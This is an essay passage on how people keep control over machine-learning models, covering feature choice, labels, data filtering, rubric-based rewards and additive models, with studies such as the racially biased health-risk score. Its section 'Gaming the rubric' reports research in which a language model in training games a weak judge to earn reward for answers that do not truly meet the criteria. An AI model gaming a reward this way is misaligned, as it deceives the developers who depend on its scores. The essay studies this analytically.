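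Breiman was right about weak models, but analysts can learn less from predictive accuracy than he hoped. Ascites and albumin predict equally well in the random forest, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them, and it doesn't show that either one causes death. Draining the fluid that builds up in ascites, for example, would not repair the liver. Explaining why patients die takes someone who knows about livers. Cox had made a similar point about prediction under changed conditions.

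### The bitter lesson

Even if expert-chosen features give people some control, models that use them may lose out to models that don't. Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, looks back over 70 years of AI research in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concludes that general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

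Sutton gives four main examples. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods defeated systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed features such as edges.

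Sutton thinks researchers keep making the same mistake because building in knowledge always helps at first and is personally satisfying. Later, the gains level off and the built-in knowledge hinders further progress, while computation becomes cheaper. More fundamentally, he argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so people should build in only the methods for discovering them, mainly search and learning. If he is right, any list of features short enough for a person to approve will leave out most of what a capable system needs.

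These cases don't all concern features. The program that beat Kasparov still evaluated positions with rules that people had written, and Sutton notes that learning played little part in it. Neural networks have since replaced such rules in chess programs, which fits his argument better. None of the four cases is like predicting who will repay a loan, where outcomes are noisy and extra computation can't supply facts that nobody recorded.

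The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that image networks succeed because people designed their first layers to recognise an object anywhere in the frame. People also choose the rest of the architecture and prepare huge training sets, so he considered it "sleight of hand" to say that the networks no longer relied on human knowledge. Later evidence is mixed. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Networks with the relevant physical symmetries built in kept their advantage as they grew, although symmetries are among the things Sutton says not to build in. By contrast, *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes a language model with 104 billion parameters that needed a hand-designed reward before it would structure and check its answers, and a version with a trillion parameters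 that learned to do both without one.

*Epistemic Compression* (2026) offers a compromise in which Sutton's lesson holds where conditions are stable and data plentiful, but experts are useful where conditions shift because they filter out spurious correlations. This is plausible and resembles Cox's position, but it assumes that experts can tell which correlations are spurious.

Language models are a hard case for every side of this debate. In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay from the ICLR Blogposts series, goes further and argues that scaling has made these models more dependent on human knowledge and given researchers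 less control over that knowledge.

Brooks seems right that human knowledge never left machine learning, but that doesn't preserve feature choice as a form of control. Engineers can build a great deal of knowledge into a network without giving anyone a named feature to exclude or correct. For example, a network designed to find a cat anywhere in a picture still has no feature called "whiskers". Building symmetry into a model of atoms doesn't provide a named feature either.

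### What the names do

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that the names were ever worth much. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he considers a small causal diagram. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The names make the diagram look very easy to understand, but the mathematics uses only the arrows and their probabilities. If we replace "season", "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, every prediction stays the same and the reader no longer has any idea what the model is about. The same code could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which in turn affects the next day's work.

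(Wentworth calls the names "labels", a word that elsewhere in this subject means recorded outcomes.)

Wentworth takes interpreting a model to mean connecting the things inside it to things in the world. Checking whether a node named "tree" tracks trees is then the same job as studying an unnamed neuron in a deep network, and the name may only get in the way. He even suggests that we are lucky deep learning is winning, because nobody assumes they understand a million unnamed neurons just by looking at them.

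The random forest in Breiman's hepatitis paper works just as well whether a feature is called "variable 12" or "ascites". But a doctor would have to look up what variable 12 was before objecting to it or noticing a wrong entry for it.

They *could* look it up, though, and here Wentworth's argument is weaker. A feature that a person has defined comes with a way of measuring it as well as a name. On a scorecard, "late payments" is a count of overdue bills in the bank's records. If somebody deleted the name, an auditor could read the counting procedure and restore the name. A learned feature is also computed by a procedure, but that procedure consists of thousands or millions of weights. So his argument applies mainly to quantities in the middle of a model that nobody measures, such as the ability that a statistician infers from exam marks and calls "verbal".

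One commenter on the post attributed the difference in readability to learning. A neural network would also be readable if people chose a meaning for every neuron and set the weights to match. Hand-built logical models are readable because people built them, whatever mathematics they use. This explanation seems right to me, and it makes the choice of features matter more than the choice between neural networks and other methods.

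### Five parameters or a trillion

Several readers thought the title *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* claimed too much. One of them, in a review in the comments, compared two models that solve the same problem, one with five unnamed parameters and one with 5,000. The first is obviously easier to understand, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people can understand neither. The reviewer suggested a more modest title, to the effect that logical and probabilistic systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

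For small models, then, the names are a convenience. The four-row scorecard for credit limits has 13 point values, so an auditor without the names could work out the whole card in an afternoon by changing one input at a time and watching the score. The bank could still exclude a row, constrain it or correct an entry. Wentworth's argument gives the bank a reason to check that each name matches its procedure, but checking would not take long.

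Even when a model is large, its structure can reduce how much a person has to inspect. Fair, Isaac's 10,000 features were manageable because any one score was a sum of at most about 100 of them. Another commenter made a similar point about large probabilistic models. If researchers found that a neural network was carrying out a standard kind of inference on some enormous diagram, that would be great progress, even if they could not read the diagram. Somebody who builds the diagram directly knows from the start what kind of inference the model carries out.

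A third commenter cited three very large systems that people wrote by hand: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light, and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. Perhaps no one person understands all of any of them, but the commenter considered them far more interpretable than learned models. A sceptic can answer that office software runs to many millions of lines and still surprises the people who maintain it. I think both are right. Programmers divide such systems into parts with known jobs, so an engineer can repair one part without understanding the rest. This gives people control over individual parts but no overview of the whole system's behaviour.

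Choosing features by hand doesn't guarantee that people can understand the model. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. To match a deep network's accuracy, a linear model often needs features so heavily engineered that they mean little to anyone, whereas the network may start from raw inputs that everybody recognises.

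The hardest case is a general model of the world, with billions of parts learned in training. Replacing a neural network with a probabilistic diagram would not help much, since nobody has time to name a billion nodes. Some nodes may have no good name in any language. One commenter asked how anybody would put into English the intuitions that the physicist Ed Witten uses to think about mathematics. A program could assign names automatically, but people would still have to check that the names were accurate, and they could not do that by reading a short procedure, as the bank's auditor can.

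## Third view: control moves to data, labels and rewards

People can steer a model without being able to name anything inside it. They choose the examples it learns from and the outcome it learns to predict, and with a language model they also choose which answers to reward during training. On the third view, oversight now consists mainly of these choices. In at least one well-documented case where people also chose the features, that choice mattered less.

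Breiman's picture of nature as a box draws attention to what happens inside it. In *The "given data" paradigm undermines both cultures*, the statistician McCormick (2021) argued that both of Breiman's cultures therefore treat the data as given. Data modellers assume a fixed process behind the data, and algorithmic modellers compare algorithms on the same fixed dataset. McCormick sees more to gain "before" and "after" the box, in deciding what data to collect and in telling policymakers how far to trust the result.

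His own field is global health. In places where most people die outside hospital and nobody formally records why, researchers can survey a relative and feed the answers to a classifier, which predicts the likely cause of death. They then study how the predicted causes vary with age or access to care. The outcome in such a study is therefore another model's prediction, and if that prediction is wrong, no choice of features in the later analysis can correct it.

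### The label on a health-risk score

US hospitals and insurers use risk scores to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, they score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital. Outsiders rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs, label and scores together with patients' later outcomes, but the researchers had all of these for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

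The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. The developer had deliberately left out race. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

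The trouble came from the label. The hospital wanted to know who would need care, but the developer had trained the model to predict each patient's cost. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients as likely reasons. Someone who gets less care than they need costs less, so a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

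The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of inputs, again without race, and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, though that was not the programme's purpose. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

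Doctors who reviewed individual patients made much less difference. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of the score, and 29.2% if it had enrolled those with the most predicted chronic conditions.

This is strong evidence for the third view. People had chosen and could name every input, and leaving out the most sensitive one had not prevented the problem. The usual accuracy checks would not have revealed it either, because they also used cost as the measure. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. But choosing a better label still takes someone who knows the subject. The count of chronic conditions also comes from medical records, so it misses undiagnosed illness, and judging how much that matters requires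 knowing how patients come to be diagnosed.

### Filtering what a language model reads

Nobody chooses a language model's features, but developers can choose the documents it learns from, which number in the hundreds of millions or more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing documents could prevent a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon.

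Their filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for telltale terms, which they had used a language model to collect from 24,453 papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, were kept. In the second stage, a small neural network, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, classified the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main language model.

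The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the text and others on filtered text, and tested them with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. In the original set, a model could get 46% of the questions right just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on the hardest version of the test. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

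The effect of the filtering also lasted. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of this further training. One of these safeguards soon stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Filtering remained effective for 10,000 steps of training on the papers that the filter was meant to remove.

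The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on a much larger model, with a weaker result. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning that followed. Before releasing the weights, it removed both but kept general coding tasks. It then tested the model on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and exercises left in. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

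So the new training would have added 57 points to K3's score, and the cuts took away 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement must have come from material Moonshot kept. This isn't surprising, since a programmer who can find and understand a bug in a large program has most of the skills needed to exploit it. Moonshot also started filtering late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 already knew about security.

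Filtering seems to work best on facts that appear in only a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this explains why two other groups that removed toxic text from training data found their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. A model can be rude without specialised knowledge, and it may need to have seen rudeness to recognise and avoid it.

Filtering gives only coarse control, even over facts. One of the filters in *Deep Ignorance* used the word list alone and removed 9.4% of the documents in the last stage of training. The neural network classified the same documents and kept nearly half of them. Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information supplied later. The filtered models answered questions on the forbidden subject well when the researchers included a relevant abstract in the prompt. The team also tried adding documents with false biology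 to the training data, but this often *increased* the models' scores on real biology.

A bank that deletes a row from a scorecard knows exactly what it has removed, whereas a developer who deletes documents has to train the model and test it to find out which learned features changed. Few organisations can afford to train and test a model at the scale of Kimi K3.1 Pro many times.

### Rewards with named parts

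After a language model has learned from documents, developers usually train it further by trial and error. The model writes several answers to each prompt, some procedure gives each answer a score, called the *reward*, and the training algorithm makes answers like the best ones more likely. In the simplest case, a program computes the reward by a fixed rule, such as 1 if the model's code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. These rule-based rewards are easy to understand, but a program can't check the answers to most questions in medicine, for example.

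Developers have therefore often learned the reward from people's choices. Annotators see two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, to the same prompt *x* and pick the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number *R* so that

Pr(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[*R*(*x*, *y*₂) − *R*(*x*, *y*₁)]).

If the reward model scores the two answers 2 and 1, it predicts a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the first. The annotators don't say why they prefer an answer, so the reward model may learn to favour anything that tends to go with good answers, such as length or neat formatting. The reward model is also a deep network that works on raw text, so it is as hard to oversee as the model it helps to train.

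Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, replaced it with what amounts to a scorecard for answers. They chose 13 criteria, such as factuality, readability and being too long, and had an existing language model grade each answer on each one. Logistic regression then found the weights, *λ*, that best predicted the annotators' choices. With the answer's length as a fourteenth feature, the reward is

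*R*(*x*, *y*) = *λ*₁*r*₁ + *λ*₂*r*₂ + … + *λ*₁₄*r*₁₄,

where each *r* is the answer's grade on one feature.

To test this, they had a small language model write 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. In assistant conversations, a different language model, acting as judge, preferred that answer to a randomly chosen one 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a standard reward model built on the same network. On a second dataset, the two methods' results were too close to show which was better, at 58% and 56%.

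People may not be needed to choose the criteria, either. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a program that finds them automatically. The program's list did about as well as Go and colleagues' list with the same number of criteria, and better with more. Sutton would have expected this. But the criteria are in plain language, so a person can still read the list and delete some.

More recent methods use a separate list of criteria, or *rubric*, for every prompt. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe, a language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

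(*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ),

where *c* is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. Here is an invented rubric that uses the researchers' weights for four levels of importance:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 (essential) | yes | yes |
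| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 0.7 (important) | yes | no |
| Mentions paracetamol as a common alternative | 0.3 (optional) | no | yes |
| Avoids telling the reader to stop the blood thinner | 0.9 (pitfall) | yes | no |
| Reward | | 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90 | 1.3 / 2.9 = 0.45 |

A pharmacist who knows nothing about machine learning could read this table, object to a weight or add a line.

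Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested each version on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded with doctors' rubrics. The version trained on a judge's single overall grade scored 23.9%. Training on rubrics that a language model wrote without help raised the score to 32.0%, and training on rubrics that it wrote from a reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. Expert knowledge therefore helped, but a good reference answer could convey it to the model as easily as a rubric written by an expert.

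The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall grade, instead of using the formula. People could still read the criteria, but they could no longer work out how much each one contributed to the grade.

Some work combines these approaches. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), programs check the criteria that have a definite answer and a language model judges the rest. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a study in which a mix of rule-based and rubric rewards did better than either alone.

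### Gaming the rubric

A language model in training gets thousands of attempts at raising its score, unlike an applicant for credit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At regular intervals, they identified the criteria that the model had newly satisfied according to the training judge, and used three stronger models to check those judgments.

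With a weak judge, the share of new successes in medicine that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often accepted answers that met only half of a criterion or only implied a claim. It was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used for both training and evaluation, so some of their gains on HealthBench may have come from fooling it. Fooling the judge is less likely to explain their 7% gain on a multiple-choice science test.

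A better judge solved only part of the problem. When the three strong models compared medical answers using the rubrics, they preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% went to checking that it was true or that it left something out. An answer about ibuprofen could meet all four criteria in the table, add a page of false claims about vitamins and still earn the full reward. The rubric's author could add a criterion about vitamins, but nobody can list every way an answer can be bad. The researchers did not test whether putting more weight on errors would fix this. Their judges were also models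 rather than doctors, although they agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agree with one another.

### Which of the five controls remain

Of the five controls, *define* is the best preserved. People still decide what counts as needing care or as a good answer, and in the hospital's case a better definition helped more than leaving out race. But training determines which features the model uses to reach the outcome they define.

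Developers can *exclude* a subject from the training data, but this is weaker than excluding a feature because the model may reconstruct the subject from the remaining data. Kimi K3.1 Pro apparently did this with hacking, and deep networks can infer a patient's race even from an X-ray. Developers can also *constrain* a model, but only loosely. A bank's rule about late payments holds for every applicant, but penalising a language model for telling people to stop their blood thinners only makes such answers rarer, and the developer has to run tests to learn how rare.

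*Read* and *correct* largely disappear. Anyone with access can read the rubric or the list of training documents, but these describe how the developer trained the model. They don't show which features of a particular question led to a particular answer, so a lender could not use them to write an accurate refusal letter. A user can put better information into the prompt, but cannot find a wrong value inside the model and replace it, as a loan officer can with a late payment on a scorecard. (Researchers are trying to make this possible by editing concepts inside trained models.)

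Developers therefore keep a rougher version of the three controls they had. Doctors and loan officers had only two of those controls, reading and correcting, and better data, labels and rewards don't restore them.

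## Fourth view: let training work inside a structure people set

Supporters of the fourth view want people to decide what form a model must take before an algorithm fits it, so that doctors and loan officers can read and correct scores again. For example, people might require the score to be a sum of separate curves, and training then finds the curves. Eloyan and Rose (2021), in *Considerations Across Three Cultures*, divide Breiman's algorithmic culture into users of interpretable algorithms and users of complex ones, and this view belongs to the first group. Hoadley's Fat Scorecard was an early example of this approach. The main worry is how much fixing the form reduces accuracy.

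### A sum of curves

The usual form is the *generalised additive model*,

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ).

E[*y*] is the expected outcome, which for a yes–no outcome is the probability of a yes. Each *f* is a curve that turns one feature's value into a number, and *b* is a constant. The function *g* converts the prediction to a scale on which these numbers can sensibly be added. For an amount of money, *g* can leave the prediction unchanged. For a probability, *g* normally converts it to log-odds, as in Fair, Isaac's scores, because a sum can be any number but a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

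Suppose a bank predicts whether customers will default, and *b* is −3.0. One customer's two late payments add 0.9, her use of half the credit limit adds 0.2, and the age of her account subtracts 0.1. The total is −2.0, which corresponds to a default probability of about 12%. If one of the late payments was the bank's mistake, a loan officer can replace the 0.9 with the curve's value for one late payment, say 0.3, which lowers the probability to about 7%. This works whatever shape the curves have. In a linear model they are straight lines and in a scorecard they are flat steps, so *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, treats both as special cases of additive models.

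There are many ways to find the curves. According to the survey, research from 2012 found that a form of *boosting*, which builds a model out of many small corrections, generally predicted best. Microsoft Research's version is the Explainable Boosting Machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a leading model of this type.

The algorithm starts with every curve flat at zero. It takes the first feature, say late payments, and compares the current predictions with what happened. Then it fits a very small decision tree to the errors, using only that feature. The tree might show that customers with two or more late payments defaulted more often than predicted. The algorithm adds a small fraction of this correction to the curve for late payments and moves on to the next feature. It goes through the whole list repeatedly, often thousands of times. At the end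 it adds up the trees for each feature, and because each tree used only one feature, the result is a curve that a person can plot. Ordinary boosted-tree programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost also add up many small trees, but one tree can use several features, so the total doesn't separate into one curve per feature.

Separate curves can't capture some effects. Using most of a credit limit might be a bad sign in a new account and harmless in an old one. An additive model can allow for this with a pair term, *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂), which people can plot as a heat map. Thirty features make 435 possible pairs, so the algorithm usually fits the single curves first, ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and keeps a few. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) included every pair in their version. They found that single curves alone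 performed worse, and that terms with three features required a prohibitive amount of computation and did not seem to help much.

### Editing a curve

Once training is over, each curve is just a table of values, and an expert can change it. Imagine that a bank's curve for income gives people with no income a value of −0.5, which lowers their risk, while people with very small incomes get +0.6. An analyst who sees this drop would be suspicious. She might discover that branch staff left the income box blank for wealthy customers they knew well, and that the computer stored each blank as a zero. She can give blanks a category of their own and change the value for a true zero to +0.6. This raises the log-odds for people who really have no income by 1.1, which multiplies their odds of default by three. Someone whose predicted risk was 5% now has a risk of about 14%. (The best-known candidate for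 such an edit is a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk.)

The edit takes a minute, but checking it takes longer. The algorithm fitted the other curves alongside the faulty one, and they may partly make up for its errors, so the analyst should hold the new curve fixed and refit the rest. She also can't rely on the test set to confirm her correction. If its records contain the same blanks, the correction could lower the measured accuracy while still improving the model for new applicants.

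### Rules about shape

Instead of repairing curves afterwards, people can restrict their shape during training. The most common restriction is the monotone constraint. Suppose the fitted default rates for customers with no, one, two and three or more late payments are

0.10, 0.14, 0.12, 0.20,

and the bank insists that risk must never fall as late payments increase. The third value breaks the rule. A standard procedure goes through the list from left to right, and when a value is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average. If the new average is lower than the value before *that*, it pools all three, and so on. With equal numbers of customers in each group, the result is

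0.10, 0.13, 0.13, 0.20.

This list is the closest to the original, in squared distance, of all lists whose values never decrease. Two values moved by 0.01 each, giving a squared distance of 0.0002. Raising 0.12 to 0.14 and leaving the rest alone would also satisfy the rule, but the squared distance would be 0.0004. If the groups differ in size, the procedure weights the average by group size. With 300 customers in the second group and 100 in the third, both would get 0.135.

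A rule like this holds for every applicant, including kinds that never appeared in the data. It applies only when everything else stays the same, so a customer with more late payments can still get a better score because of a longer history with the bank. In a model with pair terms, the rule has to hold for the sum of the curve and its pair terms, at every value of the other features.

Monotone constraints don't require an additive model. Programs for ordinary boosted trees can enforce them by rejecting any split that would break the rule, so a bank can constrain a model that nobody there can interpret. But the dip from 0.14 to 0.12 may be noise, or it may come from accounts the bank has already closed, like the odd pattern on the earlier scorecard. The constraint removes the dip in either case, so an analyst should look at the unconstrained curve first.

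### Known mechanisms

Scientists sometimes know much more than whether a curve should rise or fall, and may have equations for the process itself. *Breiman's two cultures* (Miller, Foti and Fox, 2021) points out that Breiman's division leaves out such mechanistic models. It also describes ways to combine them with parts learned from data.

Their main example is forecasting blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes, using a glucose monitor, a food diary and a record of insulin doses. They wanted forecasts that would still make sense if the person ate or injected something different. A standard time-series model and a neural network both failed, sometimes predicting a large rise in glucose after a large dose of insulin, even though insulin lowers glucose. Physiologists had already built a simulator of how insulin, glucose and carbohydrates interact, but it was too rigid for data from everyday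 life, where people forget to log snacks and their sensitivity to insulin varies over the day.

Miller and colleagues kept the simulator and let its parameters change over time. A simple statistical process tracks the slow changes, and a neural network converts them into parameters with a physiological meaning. The simulator's equations still produce the forecast, so food and insulin must account for most of the predicted changes in glucose. The model therefore has the parameters with subject-matter meaning that Cox asked for, even though it also contains a neural network.

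Having the right equations doesn't guarantee the right conclusions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups took the standard equations for how an infection spreads and used data such as people's movements or the dates of school closures to set how fast it spread. Miller and colleagues cite a simulation study which concluded that one prominent model of this kind was too flexible to separate the effects of several policies reliably. The data were not enough to determine the values of its parameters, even though the parameters had clear names.

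People can also provide a first guess for the algorithm to correct. In *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled*, Mukhopadhyay and Wang (2020) start from a simple bell curve for the outcome and multiply it by a learned correction. In their artificial example, half the points lie around a rising line and half around a falling one, so the average outcome is zero everywhere and ordinary regression finds no relationship. At *x* = 2, the correction has two humps, which shows the analyst that outcomes cluster around 2 and −2 and that the bell curve was the wrong guess.

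### Why a simple model may be accurate enough

Breiman would have expected this structure to make predictions less accurate. He graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma. When Hoadley objected that Fair, Isaac's models were both accurate and interpretable, Breiman replied that they were an exception.

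Rudin argues that they are the norm, and she uses Breiman's own Rashomon effect to explain why. If a great many models predict about equally well, they fill whole regions of the space of possible models. Simple models can come close to most complicated ones. A very wiggly curve, for example, usually has a smoother curve near it that gives almost the same predictions. A large enough region of good models is therefore likely to contain a simple one.

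Noise makes these regions larger. A model that is wrong about 25% of the time will typically have a measured error that varies by about 1.4 percentage points by chance from one test set of 1,000 cases to another, compared with only about 0.3 points for a model that is wrong about 1% of the time. So when outcomes are noisy, an analyst can't tell as many models apart. Noise also makes complicated models do worse on new cases, because they fit accidents in the training data. Analysts respond by limiting themselves to simpler families of models, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good.

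This reasoning depends on noise in the data, so it doesn't extend to photographs or language, where the input nearly determines the label. It also depends on what counts as simple, which for Rudin means a model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. That includes small additive models and carefully optimised decision trees. The algorithm Breiman used for trees picks the best question at each step and never reconsiders the earlier ones. Computers can now search among whole trees, and according to Rudin they find small, accurate ones within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

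Her experience with New York's manholes fits the argument. Her team tried boosting and other complex methods, and none improved on logistic regression. But the argument only makes it likely that a good simple model exists. It doesn't guarantee one for a particular dataset, or show that an expert would accept the features the model uses.

### Breiman's own table

Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten datasets, which allows a rough test of Rudin's explanation. The table below shows the error rates on unseen cases for seven of them. The last column is the proportion of the single tree's errors that the forest eliminated.

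| Data | Forest | Single tree | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% | 4% |
| Types of glass | 22.0% | 30.4% | 28% |
| Soybean diseases | 5.7% | 8.6% | 34% |
| Satellite images | 8.6% | 14.8% | 42% |
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% | 51% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% | 64% |
| Printed letters | 3.4% | 12.4% | 73% |

For diabetes, the forest misclassified about eight fewer of the 768 people in the data than the single tree did, so a doctor who wanted to read the model could use the tree and lose almost no accuracy. For letters, the tree misclassified about 620 of the 5,000 test cases and the forest only 170. Rudin would predict this pattern, because a letter's shape nearly determines which letter it is, while a few medical measurements leave much doubt about who has diabetes.

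The other rows fit the pattern less well. The forest still misclassified about 22% of the glass samples, yet it eliminated more than a quarter of the tree's errors, possibly because a high error rate can come from too few examples as well as from noise. There were only 214 glass samples across six types. We also can't tell how noisy a problem is from its subject. Breast cancer and diabetes are both medical problems, but the breast cancer features were ratings of cells from the tumour itself, which nearly settle the diagnosis.

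The letters also show that a simple model can fall short even when people choose its features. People had already reduced each image to 16 numbers they designed, such as the letter's width and number of edges. The single tree used the same 16 numbers as the forest and did far worse. Better optimisation might close some of the gap, but a tree that fits on an index card has little room for rules that distinguish 26 letters.

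### Teenagers' lives and civil wars

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues organised a larger test in sociology, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Challenge participants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers gave them the outcomes for half of the families and kept the rest for testing.

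They measured accuracy by

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when always guessing the average),

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Of the 160 teams, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers' benchmark was a regression with four variables that an expert had picked: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries were only slightly better than this, and many were worse.

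*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. This time the benchmark used a single variable that a computer picked. The extra modelling raised *R*² by a median of 0.01, and for 31% of the outcomes the benchmark did better. For height at age 15, the best procedure reached an *R*² of 0.62, while the benchmark, which used only the child's sex, reached 0.33. When the researchers added one variable by hand, the child's height relative to others at age nine, the resulting two-variable model also reached 0.62.

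These results are weaker support for simple models than they look. When no model can predict evictions, a simple one will do about as well as a complex one. The samples were also small for methods that need a lot of data, and Cantrell and colleagues expect that complex models may gain more in government registers, which cover far more people. But they also cite a study in which a small survey predicted births better than a large register, mostly because the survey's designers had thought to ask people whether they intended to have children.

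Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found 12 papers that predicted civil wars, tested the predictions on separate data and shared all their code. They found serious errors only in the four that reported that complex models such as random forests did much better than logistic regression.

The errors were forms of *data leakage*, in which a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, so the filled-in values could contain information about the test cases. In another, some of the features were proxies for the outcome. After the errors were corrected, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01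 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The leaks had inflated the scores of both kinds of model, but the complex models were better at using the leaked information.

Readable features help people catch some of these mistakes. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure. Anyone with some medical knowledge would object to that feature on seeing its name. But Kapoor and Narayanan offer no evidence that theory alone makes a model accurate. Another of the 12 papers reported that a model with theoretically informed features beat its rivals, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the advantage was not statistically significant.

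### Boosted trees and pretrained networks

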